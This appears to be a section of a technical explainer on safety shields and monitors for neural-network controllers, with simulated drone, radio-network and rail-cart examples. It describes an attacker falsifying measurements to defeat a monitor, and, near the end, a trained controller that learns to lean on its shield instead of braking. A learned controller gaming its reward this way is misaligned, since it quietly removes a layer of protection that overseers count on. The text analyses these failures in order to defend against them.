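In a simulation with six cells and eight measurements, the monitor could withstand one false measurement, and the attacker falsified two. The result depended on how the monitor used the states that were consistent with the data:

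| What the monitor acted on | Highest load (safety limit 1) | Switched to fallback |
|---|---|---|
| One possible state, which the attacker could select | 52.9 | Never |
| The worst possible state | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The worst possible state, without correcting for its own delay | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The last monitor failed because it needed several measurements to estimate the state, so each estimate was out of date by the time it was ready. The load passed the limit at step 16, two steps before the monitor reacted. A shield that filters its sensor readings over time has the same delay, and its designer must count it as part of the reaction delay.

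Trusted measurements help more than extra untrusted ones. With two counters inside the base stations, where the attacker couldn't reach them, the monitor could withstand one false measurement from the phones. With three, it could withstand false data from all six phone channels, because the three counters were enough to determine the state. For the cart, one protected distance sensor wired only to the shield helps more than any number of sensors that an attacker can reach. Digital signatures can't replace a protected sensor, because they prove who sent a reading but not that the reading is true.

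These results come from a simplified linear model of a radio network. The argument about indistinguishable states applies equally to motors, but the number of sensors a particular machine needs must be determined from a model of that machine.

### A shield in a simulated forest

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) measured how much a shield helps an imperfect network. The network flies a simulated quadrotor between tree trunks to a series of waypoints within a time limit. The quadrotor's forward-facing camera measures colour and depth, but its field of view is only 73 degrees.

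The shield remembers for 15 seconds where the camera saw obstacles and limits the drone's speed towards them. It also holds horizontal speed to 0.7 m/s in directions the camera cannot see, except when the drone retraces its own path. If the drone comes within 0.45 m of a remembered obstacle, the shield takes over, backs the drone along the path it has just flown, and then nudges it towards the next waypoint. Lee flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield:

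| Result | Without the shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 38 (21.1%) | 94 (52.2%) |
| Crash | 130 (72.2%) | 40 (22.2%) |
| Out of time | 5 (2.8%) | 42 (23.3%) |
| Other | 7 (3.9%) | 4 (2.2%) |

The benefit is far too large to be due to chance, and five other versions of the network gained about as much, between 30.0 and 34.4 percentage points. In the densest forests, successes rose from 4 to 28 out of 60. But 12 missions succeeded only without the shield, and 8 ended in a crash only with it. Some of these cases may be due to chance, because results vary between flights of the same mission.

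Many of the avoided crashes became timeouts. The drones that ran out of time had typically reached 71% of their waypoints, flying at about 0.85 m/s, compared with 1.24 m/s in successful missions. They were subject to the speed limit for unseen directions for an average of 25 seconds, more than twice as long as the successful drones. A drone that turned its camera before moving sideways might lose less time, but Lee has not tested this.

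Lee states that the shield has no formal guarantee. The proof covers only one remembered obstacle and assumes the drone follows every command exactly. The program corrects the command for up to 24 points in turn, and a later correction can undo an earlier one. Lee also revised the shield after trying it on 36 of the 180 missions, although the success rate on the other 144 was almost the same, at 52.1%.

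The trial did not test timing on a drone's own computer, because the software ran on an NVIDIA L4, a data-centre GPU. Even on that hardware, the shield was meant to send a command every 10 milliseconds, but the longest gap between commands in a mission was typically 100 milliseconds and sometimes as much as 180. The neural network and the shield took turns in a single thread, so the shield was delayed whenever the network ran slowly.

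### Crashes with the shield in control

The first version of Lee's shield reduced crashes from 27 to 11 in a pilot of 36 missions. In 10 of those 11 crashes, the shield was controlling the drone. Eight of those 10 crashes were into trunks beside or behind the camera. The shield limited the network's commands near obstacles but did not apply the same limits to its own commands when it backed the drone away.

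Lee then made the shield's manoeuvres obey the limits and slowed the retreat from 0.5 to 0.3 m/s. On the same missions, crashes fell to 9, and the shield was flying in 7 of them. This time, six of those seven collisions were with trunks in full view. The shield takes over when the drone is close to an obstacle, so some of these crashes may already have been unavoidable. But the change in where the crashes happened suggests that the shield's manoeuvres caused many of the earlier ones.

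In the other two crashes, the drones hit the ground. The shield commands a climb when the drone sinks below 0.8 m, and Lee counts anything below 0.3 m as ground contact. These drones were descending at about 3 m/s, so they covered the half metre between the two heights in about 0.17 seconds. The simulated drone takes 0.24 seconds to begin responding to a command, so the climb command came too late. A fixed height threshold was the wrong limit, and Lee now plans to use one based on predicted height.

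The fallback therefore needs at least as much testing as the rest of the shield, and the tests should start from situations where the shield would use it. For the cart, this means testing full braking at the highest permitted speed with the heaviest and least stable load.

### Overriding a human pilot

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has a much simpler fallback than Lee's drone, a single roll and pull-up. In May 2016, it rescued an unconscious student pilot after several warnings had failed. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed an order to recover as the student's aircraft fell through 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000. A cockpit voice said "altitude", and later "pull up". The instructor shouted a third time at 9,000 feet, at about the moment the system took control. The student could not respond to any of these warnings,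 so only a system that could take over the controls could help.

The rescue is strong evidence that the manoeuvre works in service. Estimating how often the system fails or intervenes unnecessarily would require records of every activation and every ground collision of an aircraft fitted with it, along with the hours flown. A list of rescues is not enough, because it leaves out the aircraft that hit the ground anyway.

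### Wrong limits and wrong braking figures

A shield enforces its limits even when they no longer match the cart's surroundings. If somebody leaves a pallet on the rail half a metre in front of the end stop, the shield still measures the distance to the stop and lets the cart hit the pallet at up to 1.37 m/s. To prevent this, the shield needs a sensor that detects objects on the rail, or the operator needs a procedure for keeping the rail clear.

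The braking figures used in a safety check can be wrong from the start. Lee's drone has a check, separate from the shield, that keeps it slow enough to stop within the free distance ahead. The check assumes that at most 0.53 seconds pass between taking a picture and starting to brake, including the time spent following old commands. When Lee measured the simulated drone, it took 0.24 seconds to begin responding and then changed speed gradually, with a time constant of 0.5 seconds. The assumed reaction time was too short, so Lee's proof that the drone would stop in time did not apply.

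The shield has a similar gap. It checks the position the drone will reach in 0.4 seconds. At 1.2 m/s that is 0.48 m ahead, but a drone with the measured response travels about 0.89 m after a stop command. The shield starts to slow the drone earlier than this, which makes up some of the difference, but how much is unproven. Designers should measure the response of the finished machine, with its real load and worn brakes, before they calculate any limits.

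### Is it better to repair the network?

When a new obstacle is permanent, developers can change the network instead of having a shield correct its outputs on every run. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with shielding in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*. Their method starts with a network that has a *barrier certificate*, a function that proves the machine never enters a forbidden region under that network's control. A new obstacle makes the certificate invalid. The method recalculates the certificate only in a box around the obstacle, and changes the network there only if necessary.

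They added three obstacles to each of two simulated control problems and ran each one 200 times:

| Problem | Method | Success | Corrections by the shield | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Shield | 97% | 1,354 | 573.2 s |
| B1 | Repair | 100% | none | 95.7 s |
| B2 | Shield | 99% | 389 | 158.6 s |
| B2 | Repair | 100% | none | 115.4 s |

The repaired networks also performed slightly better at the task itself, with about six fewer failed runs in the first problem and two fewer in the second. Repair takes all its computing time at the beginning, while a shield takes a little on every run. At the measured rates, repair takes less total time after about 34 runs in the first problem and 146 in the second.

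The timing result has little bearing on a shield like the cart's. Lv and colleagues ran both methods on a 32-core workstation, where their shield took nearly three seconds of computing time per run in the first problem. A table lookup like the cart's takes less than a microsecond, so repairing the network would save almost no computing time.

Repair also leaves the machine unprotected until the work is complete. Across the four problems that Lv and colleagues studied, repair for the first new obstacle took between 50 seconds and more than 15 minutes. Repair therefore suits lasting changes better than obstacles that come and go, for which a shield is better suited. The two also work well together, since without a shield the machine must stand still during the repair.

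### Do very small networks still need a shield?

A small enough network removes irregular timing, one of the usual reasons for a shield. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* reports that forty networks took between 10 and 259 microseconds per command on a microcontroller. Each network's time varied by less than 25 nanoseconds, or about three clock cycles. Even the slowest left the processor free for more than 97% of each control period, which is plenty of time for a shield.

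The networks balance a pole on a cart or fly a quadrotor. The developers adjust the weights by trial and error, then test the network in many random simulated situations. They add any failures to the training set and repeat the process until the network passes. Passing gives a statistical guarantee that, with a chosen level of confidence, the probability of failure is below a chosen limit.

Such a guarantee takes many tests. To be 99% confident that fewer than one situation in 1,000 leads to a failure, a developer needs to run 4,603 random tests with no failures. For one in a million, it takes about 4.6 million. The guarantee also covers only situations like those in the simulation, which included random sensor errors of about 5%. For example, a network that passed every test on a dry rail may still fail on a greasy one. If developers later compress or retrain the network, they have to repeat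 the tests.

A shield also depends on correct assumptions about the rail, but they are few and explicit. An engineer can measure the braking deceleration and compare it with the assumed 2 m/s². Checking whether a simulation included everything that matters is much harder. A small, well-tested network is still worth having, because the shield has to intervene less often.

### Can a network learn to rely on the shield?

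Suppose developers train the cart's network with the shield switched on and reward it only for reaching the end of the rail quickly. The best strategy is to always propose full speed, because the shield lowers the speed along its limit curve and the cart arrives as fast as the rules allow. The network never learns to brake, since failing to brake never reduces its reward.

If the network never brakes by itself, the cart loses a layer of protection, and every failure of the shield causes a crash. In the earlier example, where the network and the shield each fail independently once in 1,000 times, the crash rate would rise from one approach in a million to one in 1,000. The cart would look just as safe in ordinary tests, because the shield would nearly always catch the error.

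The danger is plausible, but Lee's trials, which come closest to testing it, don't confirm it. Lee trained the networks without the shield, so they can't have learned to rely on it. However, the main network largely repeated the last command sent to the drone and made little use of the camera, which could have a similar effect. After the shield had steered the drone around a trunk, the network might continue in the new direction.

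Lee suspected that this explained part of the shield's success. But a version of the network that received neither the last command nor the measured speed gained 31.7 percentage points from the shield, compared with 31.1 for the main version. All six networks had similar success rates under the shield, so it is still unclear how much they contribute. Lee proposes flying the same missions with a simple program that heads straight for each waypoint. If it does equally well, the shield accounts for most of the success.

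Developers can guard against this dependence by penalizing the network in training each time the shield corrects it. They can also run each new version in simulation with the shield switched off and count the collisions. If that count rises after retraining while the results with the shield stay the same, the network has begun to rely on the shield.
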